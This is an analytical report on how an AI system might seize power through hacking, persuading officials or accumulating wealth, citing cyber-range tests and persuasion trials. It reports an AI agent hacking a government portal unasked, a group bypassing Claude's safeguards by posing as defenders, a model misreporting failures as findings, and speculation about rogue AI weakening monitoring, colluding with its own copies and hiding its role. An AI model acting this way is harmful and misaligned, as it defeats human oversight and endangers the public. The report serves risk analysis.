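A strong ability can make up for a weak one, but the formula sets a separate minimum for each component. Suppose it requires a score of at least 50 in both intrusion and concealment for a cyber takeover. A system that scores 80 in intrusion and 30 in concealment would fail. But if it breaks in so fast that the operation is over before anyone can respond, it may hardly need to hide. The true requirement might be that the two scores add up to at least 100, which this system meets.

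The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) presents a strong version of this idea, arguing that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If that is right, bundles are much more flexible than a list suggests, and routes open earlier than the formula predicts. There are presumably limits, though, since mathematical ability would not give an AI the human face that some identity checks require.

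Routes can also combine. In the original example, the economic route opens in month 28, when the AI has enough business skill. If the AI could instead persuade experienced managers to run its companies, the route would open in month 20, when its persuasion is good enough and its autonomy already is. The formula can count this combination as a fifth route. But four routes have eleven possible combinations of two or more, and nobody has worked out the requirements of the basic four.

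Improving defences cause a different problem, because they raise the capability levels that the routes require. Carlsmith expects the world to have much better defences, including some that use AI, by the time AI systems seek power. Suppose AI's skill at intrusion is 50 and rises 10 points a year, and the cyber route requires 70. AI reaches that level in two years if it stays fixed, in four if defenders raise it by 5 points a year, and never if they raise it by 10.

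A route can close again. The formula uses the date when each component first becomes good enough and assumes that it stays so, but a route is open only while all its components are good enough at once. If AI can break into the necessary systems in month 6 but defenders fix the weaknesses in month 20, the cyber route won't be open in month 30, even if every component has been good enough at some point.

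Failed attempts might prompt such improvements. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He also warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so there could be fewer warnings as the danger grows. Jackson and colleagues suggest including the contest between attack and defence in risk models or updating the models often. The first option requires many more uncertain estimates, and some of the workshop's experts doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

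Finally, no list of routes is complete. Each pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* follows a single scenario, and the paper acknowledges that other plausible scenarios exist and that real risks may combine. Jackson and colleagues describe many current risk estimates as effectively lower bounds because some routes are missing. A catch-all branch like Barrett and Baum's is a useful reminder of these missing routes, but nobody can say when an unidentified route will open.

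In the example, an unlisted route that opened in month 15 would set the date, however carefully the other four had been dated. Unlisted requirements would push the date later, and there are probably plenty of those too, since practical obstacles tend to become obvious only when someone tries to carry out a plan. The formula could therefore give a date that is too early or too late, even if every date that went into it were right.

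## Cyber operations

On the cyber route, breaking into computers is only the start. The full bundle probably includes at least five abilities:

- finding weaknesses in software and using them to break in
- working for long periods without human help
- keeping access, along with enough computing power to go on running
- turning access into control of physical systems or of a state
- holding that control while people try to recover

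During 2026, AI became much better at breaking into computer systems and at working without human help. There is much less evidence that it can keep the access it gains, and the history of cyber warfare suggests that using hacked computers to rule is far harder than hacking them.

### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the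 next-best model.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

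The Last Ones was a fairly easy target, with weak defences and a way in that AISI had planted. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

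GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were only 75%, that would happen about 3% of the time, so it is probably very reliable on this network. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models therefore worked alone for much of a day or longer. They also went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

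Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for and respond to intruders. The result therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage on a live network. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

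AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login details. This makes the result weaker evidence about a hacker who starts from outside. The error matters less for takeover, because an AI agent that a company already uses would start inside the company's network.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. But this is roughly the right test for takeover, because a system that wanted control would not refuse to hack something for its own ends. Outside filters and monitors might still stop it, but they are part of the defences it would face and don't affect its skill.

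Models still fail against harder targets, at least some of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

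These scores have risen much faster than testers expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI thinks much of the gain is a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, developers will find it hard to limit models' intrusion skill without also limiting the abilities their customers pay for.

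### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of AI doing most of the work in an attack on real networks. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group bypassed Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

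That figure is impressive, but it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how close it was to managing alone. An operation that is 90% automated still stops if nobody does the other 10%, particularly if that part includes the most important decisions. Espionage is also much easier than taking control, because spies need to copy information only once, and it remains useful even if the victim cuts off their access the next day.

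In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, although nobody had told it to attack Australia. It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that it reached four government systems. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

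The people involved were slow to react. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI noticed only in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity after another incident. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. An AI could have used such access for about two months before even its developer knew. Still, reading files on a statistics portal is far from running a health service, and the agent got in through a public website, not a military network.

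The Medicare breach was one of several that year. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This suggests that real networks are often easier to enter than Zero Energy was, since many organisations don't follow the practices that AISI built into it.

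Human attackers have started to benefit too. As late as September, nobody had observed a large rise in cyberattacks to match the new capabilities, but by November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a "marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), these attacks used no new kinds of weakness, and standard precautions could have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, but criminals mostly ran them with freely available tools and cheap models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best models could avoid detection.

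### Keeping access and computing power

A developer can shut down an AI system that depends on the developer's computers. To become independent, the system would have to copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, to machines the developer does not control, and then keep those machines running.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $96,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, which is about $11 an hour. A thousand copies would cost about $96 million, which an AI that was very good at hacking might be able to steal.

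Finding suitable machines and keeping them is harder. Large models need many specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners keep track of them. An owner might notice an unexplained bill or a slowdown in paying customers' work. If an AI spread its copies across machines taken in many smaller thefts, each theft would be harder to spot, but investigators would have more traces to follow and the AI would have more machines to replace as owners reclaimed them.

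Tests of this are still rudimentary. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tasks on "simplified self-replication", in which a model tries to copy itself across computers. Models from early 2025 were fairly good at obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent it. Stronger models might avoid those checks by breaking in, as Zero Energy suggests. But the published range results cover only breaking into a computer for a day, which is a different task from running on it for a year.

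### From access to control

No cyber operation has conquered a country, and very few have even forced a government to change its mind. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three decades of cyber operations in armed conflict and found that hacking had worked best for spying. In warfare it has mainly supported other forces. Russian hackers helped the invasion of Georgia in 2008, but the main effort was a ground offensive. The US operation in Venezuela briefly cut power to Caracas, but special forces still had to carry out the rest of the operation.

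Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the most famous case of hacking that caused physical damage. It disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009 by interfering with the machines that controlled the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, making the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. It may have destroyed around a thousand centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

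The attackers had the resources of states, detailed knowledge of the equipment and years to prepare. Bahrami and colleagues add that the attackers did not need to destroy any particular centrifuge on any particular day, which made the task much easier than most military ones. Even so, Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Once researchers had found the malware, its victims could remove it and defend against similar attacks. The attackers disabled some machines for a while but never gained control over what Iran did with its uranium.

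An AI trying to take over would need to control many systems at the times it chose and keep control after people found out, which Stuxnet did not make possible.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains such disappointments more generally with what he calls the *subversive trilemma*. A cyber operation can be fast, have intense effects or stay under the attacker's control, but improving one of these tends to make the others worse. An attacker who hurries, for example, has less time to study the target, so the effects may be weaker or less predictable. Stuxnet's makers achieved fairly intense effects and good control by spending years on it.

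Cyberattacks also work badly as threats. If a hacker proves that they can shut down a power grid, the grid's engineers learn where to look for the weakness and can fix it, whereas a government can display a nuclear weapon without making it less dangerous. Bahrami and colleagues quote the maxim that cyber weapons are "better used than threatened". An AI that tried to rule by blackmail would need to keep finding new weaknesses as people repaired the ones it revealed.

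The problem is worse for an AI than for a state, because a state that blinds an enemy's radar can then send in its air force. An AI that controls only hacked computers has no soldiers to send in. It would need people, robots or weapons, which belong mainly to other routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats cyber offence and sudden loss of control as separate pathways, which seems sensible, since a terrible cyberattack could leave people in charge.

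However, the gap between access and control is much narrower when the target is made of software. Whoever controls the computers on which a company trains its AI can, in principle, change what the next model learns. An AI that secretly controlled its developer's systems might not need to attack a power station for a long time, because it could use the developer's chips, weaken the monitoring and influence its successors. The gap would also be narrower in a country that had automated its factories or army, because hacking the machines would give the AI the workers or soldiers it lacked.

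### Could AI outrun the repairs?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber operations have historically been weak largely because people had to carry them out, and they do not expect this weakness to last. Human teams are limited in how many attacks they can prepare, how many campaigns they can run at once and how fast they can replace their tools. AI loosens all of these limits. If attacks come faster than victims can recover, effects that are individually reversible could become permanent in practice.

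One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables 9 networks a day and repair teams can restore 10, the teams keep up and few networks are down for long. If the attacker reaches 12 a day, the backlog grows by 2 a day, and after 100 days 200 networks are out of action. Raising the rate of attack by a third has turned brief outages into a lasting crisis. This is another way steady progress in AI could produce a sudden change.

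Evidence since they wrote in March 2026 supports their claims about speed and scale. A run against Zero Energy costs less than most security consultants charge for a day, and a system could launch thousands of runs at once. The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, and its *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

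But the example assumes that the attacker can keep disabling networks at the same rate. In practice, each attack may reveal a weakness that defenders can fix everywhere, so later attacks need new weaknesses. People can also disconnect important machines from the internet or go back to running them by hand, which is expensive but far better than losing control of them. The argument is stronger for an AI that can find new weaknesses faster than people can repair old ones, and Zero Energy makes that prospect fairly realistic.

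Even a backlog that grew forever would cause disruption without putting the AI in control of society. It could do catastrophic damage, which would give the attacker a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense. But an AI that kept a continent's electricity off would probably shut down many of its own computers. To take over, it would need to keep the grid running while preventing people from using it to fight back. That requires much finer control than causing a blackout, and AI has so far shown less improvement in control than in the other parts of Maschmeyer's trilemma.

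### Defenders with the same AI

Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, and they have the advantage of knowing their own networks and being able to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber restrictions only to approved security users, so defenders should get some of the best tools before criminals do.

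Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more for now. An attacking system gets a clear signal of success when it breaks in, and AI learns and works best with such signals. A defending system often has no clear sign of whether it has prevented anything. It also has to act on live networks, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Most organisations therefore want a person to approve each important step, which makes defence much slower than attack.

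This is a convincing account of how companies normally behave, but they might behave differently during a takeover attempt. Managers who refuse to accept an hour's outage for a security update might accept a week's if they believed that an AI was seizing their systems. The disadvantage Chismon describes would then shrink, because defenders would be more willing to disrupt their own systems. But they would have to recognise the attempt in time, so much depends on whether the AI could hide it.

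Defenders would also need AI that they could trust. A rogue AI might find a copy of itself guarding the network, an advantage that human criminals don't usually have. If the copy shared its goals, it could ignore the intrusion or assist it, much as the factory's AI auditors did in Christiano's story. Using several models from different developers should reduce this risk, though models trained in similar ways might share some faults.

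### The slowest part

Breaking into networks is probably no longer the bottleneck for the cyber route. AI systems can now enter a hardened corporate network reliably and cheaply, and real organisations are often much easier to break into. Intrusion may still be the bottleneck for the best-defended targets, since no model has solved Irregular's hardest challenges and AISI has not yet published results for a range like Zero Energy with a security team actively defending it. But AI systems are improving at intrusion so quickly that it seems unlikely to limit the cyber route for long.

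Company thresholds do not extend much further than this. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models. The definition covers only attacks, so a model could meet it without being able to keep control of the systems it compromises.

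The need to work alone for long periods is probably not the main obstacle either, though the longest typical runs on Zero Energy lasted less than two days and a takeover might take months. A more serious obstacle is keeping access and computing power when their owners are determined to take them back. The lack of good tests makes it hard to say how much progress AI has made.

The most likely bottleneck is keeping control of hacked systems when people try to recover them. States with large budgets and armies have rarely managed this by hacking, and faster hacking would solve only part of the problem. How long this remains the bottleneck may depend less on AI's skill than on what people connect to it. If a country's power stations, factories and weapons all ran without human operators, fewer people would be there to take back control by hand, and an intruder could need little beyond the skills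 AI already has.

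## Persuading key people

An AI that controlled only hacked computers would still need people to act for it in the physical world, and persuasion is one way to get their help. Shifting many people's opinions slightly, as an election campaign does, is very different from persuading a few people with authority to take a specific, high-stakes action. For example, a general might keep troops in their barracks during a crisis, or a chief executive might switch off the monitoring of an AI.

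Suppose people's willingness to do something runs from 0 to 100, and they do it if their willingness is above 50. Suppose also that an AI can raise anyone's willingness by 10 points. In a close election, many voters' willingness to vote for the AI's preferred candidate is in the 40s, so the AI could change the result. A general whose willingness to betray the government is 5 would move to 15 and still refuse.

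Mass persuasion could help with a takeover, perhaps by electing a leader who trusts AI or by making the public less willing to resist. But the AI would still need that leader to do what it wanted. The persuasion route therefore depends mainly on key people, and its bundle probably includes:

- access to the right people
- a good model of what moves each of them
- persuasion that lasts for months
- political strategy, such as knowing whom to approach first
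- avoiding exposure by people who are not persuaded

The last item is easy to overlook. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on how persuasive AI could become, gives the example of Rasputin. He gained great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, largely because they were vulnerable and believed he could heal their son, but people he had not won over murdered him.

### Trials with the public

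*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people's agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

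Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Giving them information about the person added less than half a point on average, but that information was fairly thin, such as the person's age, party and initial opinion. An AI that had read ten years of a minister's emails would know much more, so understanding each target could still be important.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured participants' opinions on British policy, again on a 100-point scale, and compared them with those of a control group that chatted about something non-political.

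| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters were strong opponents. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

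AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited AI to human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

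Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Other trials also found that AI can change opinions, but suggest that results depend heavily on the setting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots on immigration and the minimum wage and measured an average effect of 0.203 scale points, against 0.135 for human persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model generally changed opinions on public policy more than written information cards did, but its results on health were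 less consistent. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

In some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When the topic was public policy, this raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more effective. Counting a model's manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate its influence.

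### From opinions to actions

A takeover would require people to act, and an AI's success at changing opinions may be a poor guide to its success at changing behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

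AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but it had the greatest effect on signing among existing supporters. This suggests that an AI seeking powerful allies should look for people who already partly agree with it. For example, an officer who thinks the government is about to lose a war would be a much better prospect than a contented one.

AI can also persuade people to give money. In the fourth experiment with human persuaders, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

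### Would it work on a general?

No one in these trials was asked to risk prison or a career. Most were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about something in which they had little at stake. A minister has advisers who can check claims, colleagues who may object, and often years of experience with people who want favours. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

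Some of the closest evidence on military officers comes from a study of how cadets respond to advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets switched 14% of the time, compared with 23% for members of the public of similar age and education.

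This might mean military training makes people harder to sway, but the cadets had also done better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, so they had less reason to change their minds. They were also students making quick judgments about pictures, which is very different from a general deciding whether to obey a president.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful with AI either. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found, in an experiment with 52 people, that those facing higher stakes relied too much on AI advice more often than those facing lower stakes. The sample was small, and an online experiment cannot impose a penalty as severe as the one for treason. Still, a frightened official with ten minutes to decide might rely on an AI more than a calm one would.

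Warning key people about AI persuasion may help protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief warnings gave some protection to participants who read them before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. Governments could easily give officials much more thorough training, but officials who use an AI all day to do their jobs can't treat every conversation with it as an attack.

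Long-term influence is the largest gap in the evidence. The effect of a single conversation fades, but nobody knows whether the effects of a hundred conversations with the same person would accumulate or whether the person would stop paying attention. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides more than 30,000 conversational turns, collected over several waves, for studying how repeated contact affects belief and trust. This still falls far short of following a senior official, such as a defence minister, for two years.

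It would also be hard for an AI to practise on key people. The 2025 trial used more than 56,000 conversations to train a system that predicted which replies would change someone's mind. There are far too few defence ministers to practise on at that scale, and one who felt manipulated might not talk to the AI again. An AI could practise on ordinary people instead, but skill at changing their opinions did not carry over even to getting them to sign a petition.

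### How many people does a coup need?

The number of people an AI would have to persuade depends on what it takes to control a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders.

But seizing a state can take far fewer supporters than running one. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Coups often succeed because they seem certain to, and an officer who hates the plotters may still do nothing if he thinks they have already won.

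A coup needs only a small group to act as long as everyone else hesitates, which considerably lowers the amount of persuasion required. In one of the report's scenarios, most military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, so the AI does not have to convince anyone that the coup is a good idea.

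AI could also replace many of the supporters a coup usually needs, including soldiers and the officials who might otherwise resign or warn the press. If machines could do most other jobs too, strikes would be much less effective. A ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power. In the extreme case, one person could carry out a coup without any human support.

That extreme case requires AI far beyond what existed when the report appeared in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. It also requires armies to use these robots widely, unless the plotters can secretly build a force of their own. Waiting until almost nobody is left to persuade could therefore take much longer than becoming good at persuasion. An AI that moved earlier would need more human help but would not have to wait for robots.

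### From a human coup to an AI takeover

According to the report, its scenarios largely carry over to AI takeover. In the human version, a company executive might secretly make AI systems loyal to himself, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until it reached the army's systems. In the AI version, the systems would pursue their own goals, which might arise by accident in training, so nobody would need to insert a secret loyalty.

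A human power grab could also lead to an AI takeover. A leader might seize power with the help of AI systems that only seemed loyal, and later lose it to them. In that case the systems would not have to persuade anyone to accept rule by machines, because their human supporters would think they were helping the leader.

The comparison is weaker where a human plotter relies heavily on their official position. A president can order troops to surround a parliament, and some may obey because he is their commander. An AI has no such office, so it would need a human to give the order, a convincing forgery, or machines that obeyed it directly. The head of an AI company can demand unrestricted access to its best model and decide how to use its computers, while an AI would have to get that access and control from people or take it.

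A human plotter can also promise his supporters jobs and money. They may not trust him, but they know roughly what rulers want and that he will still need people afterwards. Someone who knowingly helped an AI would have to wonder what it would do once it no longer needed human help. This might make it harder for an AI to recruit people, unless it hid its role or found someone who wanted AI to rule.

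Finally, a coup gives control of only one country. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that if rapid progress gave the country leading in AI an extreme advantage, controlling that country might ultimately be enough to control the rest of the world. If several countries had similar AI systems, a coup in one of them might mainly alarm the others.

Some defences would work against both dangers. For example, the report recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers, so that no single system could mislead every officer at once.

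### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way." *Levels of superpersuasion* largely agrees, and compares an AI limited to text to a brilliant chess program that loses to a mediocre player because it has only half its pieces. Famous persuaders also owed much of their success to their circumstances, so even an AI with their talents might find few people ready to follow it.

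Evolution is another reason for doubt. One reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay that takes the opposite side, pointed out that people's success in having children has long depended partly on persuading others but hardly at all on mathematics. Human persuaders may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible than human mathematicians are. The same reader admitted that AI's existing skill at argument was evidence against this.

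Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. Bocconi University described a study in which small models matched humans at writing a single persuasive message, and suggested a ceiling. In the 2025 trial, ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. But conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single message, and some kinds of extra training helped more than size did. A limit in one format is therefore weak evidence of a limit on persuasion in general. AI's later victory over elite debaters also rules out a ceiling at the level of skilled humans, at least in text.

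It remains very uncertain how far above that level AI could go. Moving someone 13 points on housing policy does not show that an AI could persuade a loyal officer to commit treason, and an AI twice as good at changing policy views might be no better at persuading officers. Caplan's example, by contrast, is harder than anything a takeover requires. An AI wouldn't need ten words that work on anyone, because it could have months to find the people whom ordinary arguments would persuade.

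*Slightly super persuasion will do* replies that people such as Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries with human abilities, so an AI could back a number of ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress. If each had an independent 2% chance of taking power, backing fifty would give about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 5% chance of exposing the AI, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one did. The AI would have to keep that risk very low or keep one exposure from ruining its other efforts, perhaps by never telling the people it backed whom they were working for.

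The essay also reports a friend's objection that power is roughly an efficient market. Unlike software, people notice when they are under attack, and they adapt and push back. The essay answers that revolutionaries have overcome this resistance before. Some have, but most people with similar ambitions failed, and those who succeeded did not face rivals with their own AI advisers.

The leaders of AI companies might be easier to win over than generals, since they already tend to expect good things from AI and talk to it often. An AI that won over a company's leader could gain access to the company's models and customers without a coup. Another reader imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that got several talented people attached to it and encouraged them to work together. But the same reader noted that the most useful people, young engineers and security experts, seemed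 unusually resistant to such attachments.

An AI might not need exceptional persuasive ability. It could openly make a good argument, for instance that a rival country is about to automate its army and that waiting would be dangerous. It could also pay people. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that much human persuasion is an exchange, and that an AI has no money or status to offer by default. An AI that had already earned or stolen a fortune could offer money, though bribing a senior official can still go badly wrong.

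A record of good advice may be the most promising substitute. The same essay suggests that an AI could gain great influence by running a company or government better than people can. If a minister has followed an AI's advice two hundred times and it has nearly always worked out, she may follow it again without much argument. The AI would learn what she cares about by doing its job, and because it could talk to her every day, the effect of one conversation would not need to last for months.

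Such trust takes time to build, especially in areas such as tax or defence, where it may be years before anyone knows whether the advice was good. It might also not extend to the requests that matter for a takeover. A minister who lets an AI draft her budget could still balk if it asked for direct command of troops, and she would probably discuss the idea with colleagues. To persuade them all, the AI might have to divide the request into many small steps that each looked reasonable, or already be advising her colleagues too.

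## Accumulating money and economic control

An AI that could not persuade people to help it might be able to pay them. Money also buys computers, laboratories, robots and lawyers, so getting rich could supply much of what an AI lacks on the other routes. The bundle for the economic route probably includes:

- earning more than it costs to run
- planning over months, and noticing when a plan has stopped working
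- dealing with competitors, fraudsters and customers who want something for nothing
- holding property through people or companies, since an AI cannot legally own anything
- turning wealth into power that a state cannot simply confiscate

There is a good deal of evidence about how well AI systems handle long tasks and some about how well they run a business, but almost none about whether they could keep wealth from a state that wanted to take it.

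### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass 40 hours, METR's tentative warning level, in about two months. It would reach a month of full-time work in nine or ten months, and a year of full-time work in just under two years.

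The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current growth rate, that would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

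A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. METR takes its human times from skilled people who are new to the project, much like freelancers, so someone who already knew a business could probably do a "27-hour" task there much faster.

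Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived screens poorly. If that gap still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes in visual computer use. METR also mentions that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of paid programming jobs, a job's pay did not predict whether a model could do it. An AI's earnings may therefore not rise steadily as its horizon lengthens, though it may be able to do some well-paid jobs early.

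Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons are misleading even for AI research. Extrapolating from a benchmark index, he estimated that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally implied horizons 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

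His starting figure is probably too high, since METR's later measurement of up to 27 hours was at only 50% reliability. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But even a benchmark horizon of five hours would be 25 times as long as 12 minutes, so there is probably still a large gap between performance on tests and in ordinary work.

### Doing a research group's work

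Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on work its own staff do regularly. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would set for an employee, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average, at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

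The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so they were not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI that made the same kind of mistake while running a shop might conclude that nobody wanted its product when the payment page was broken.

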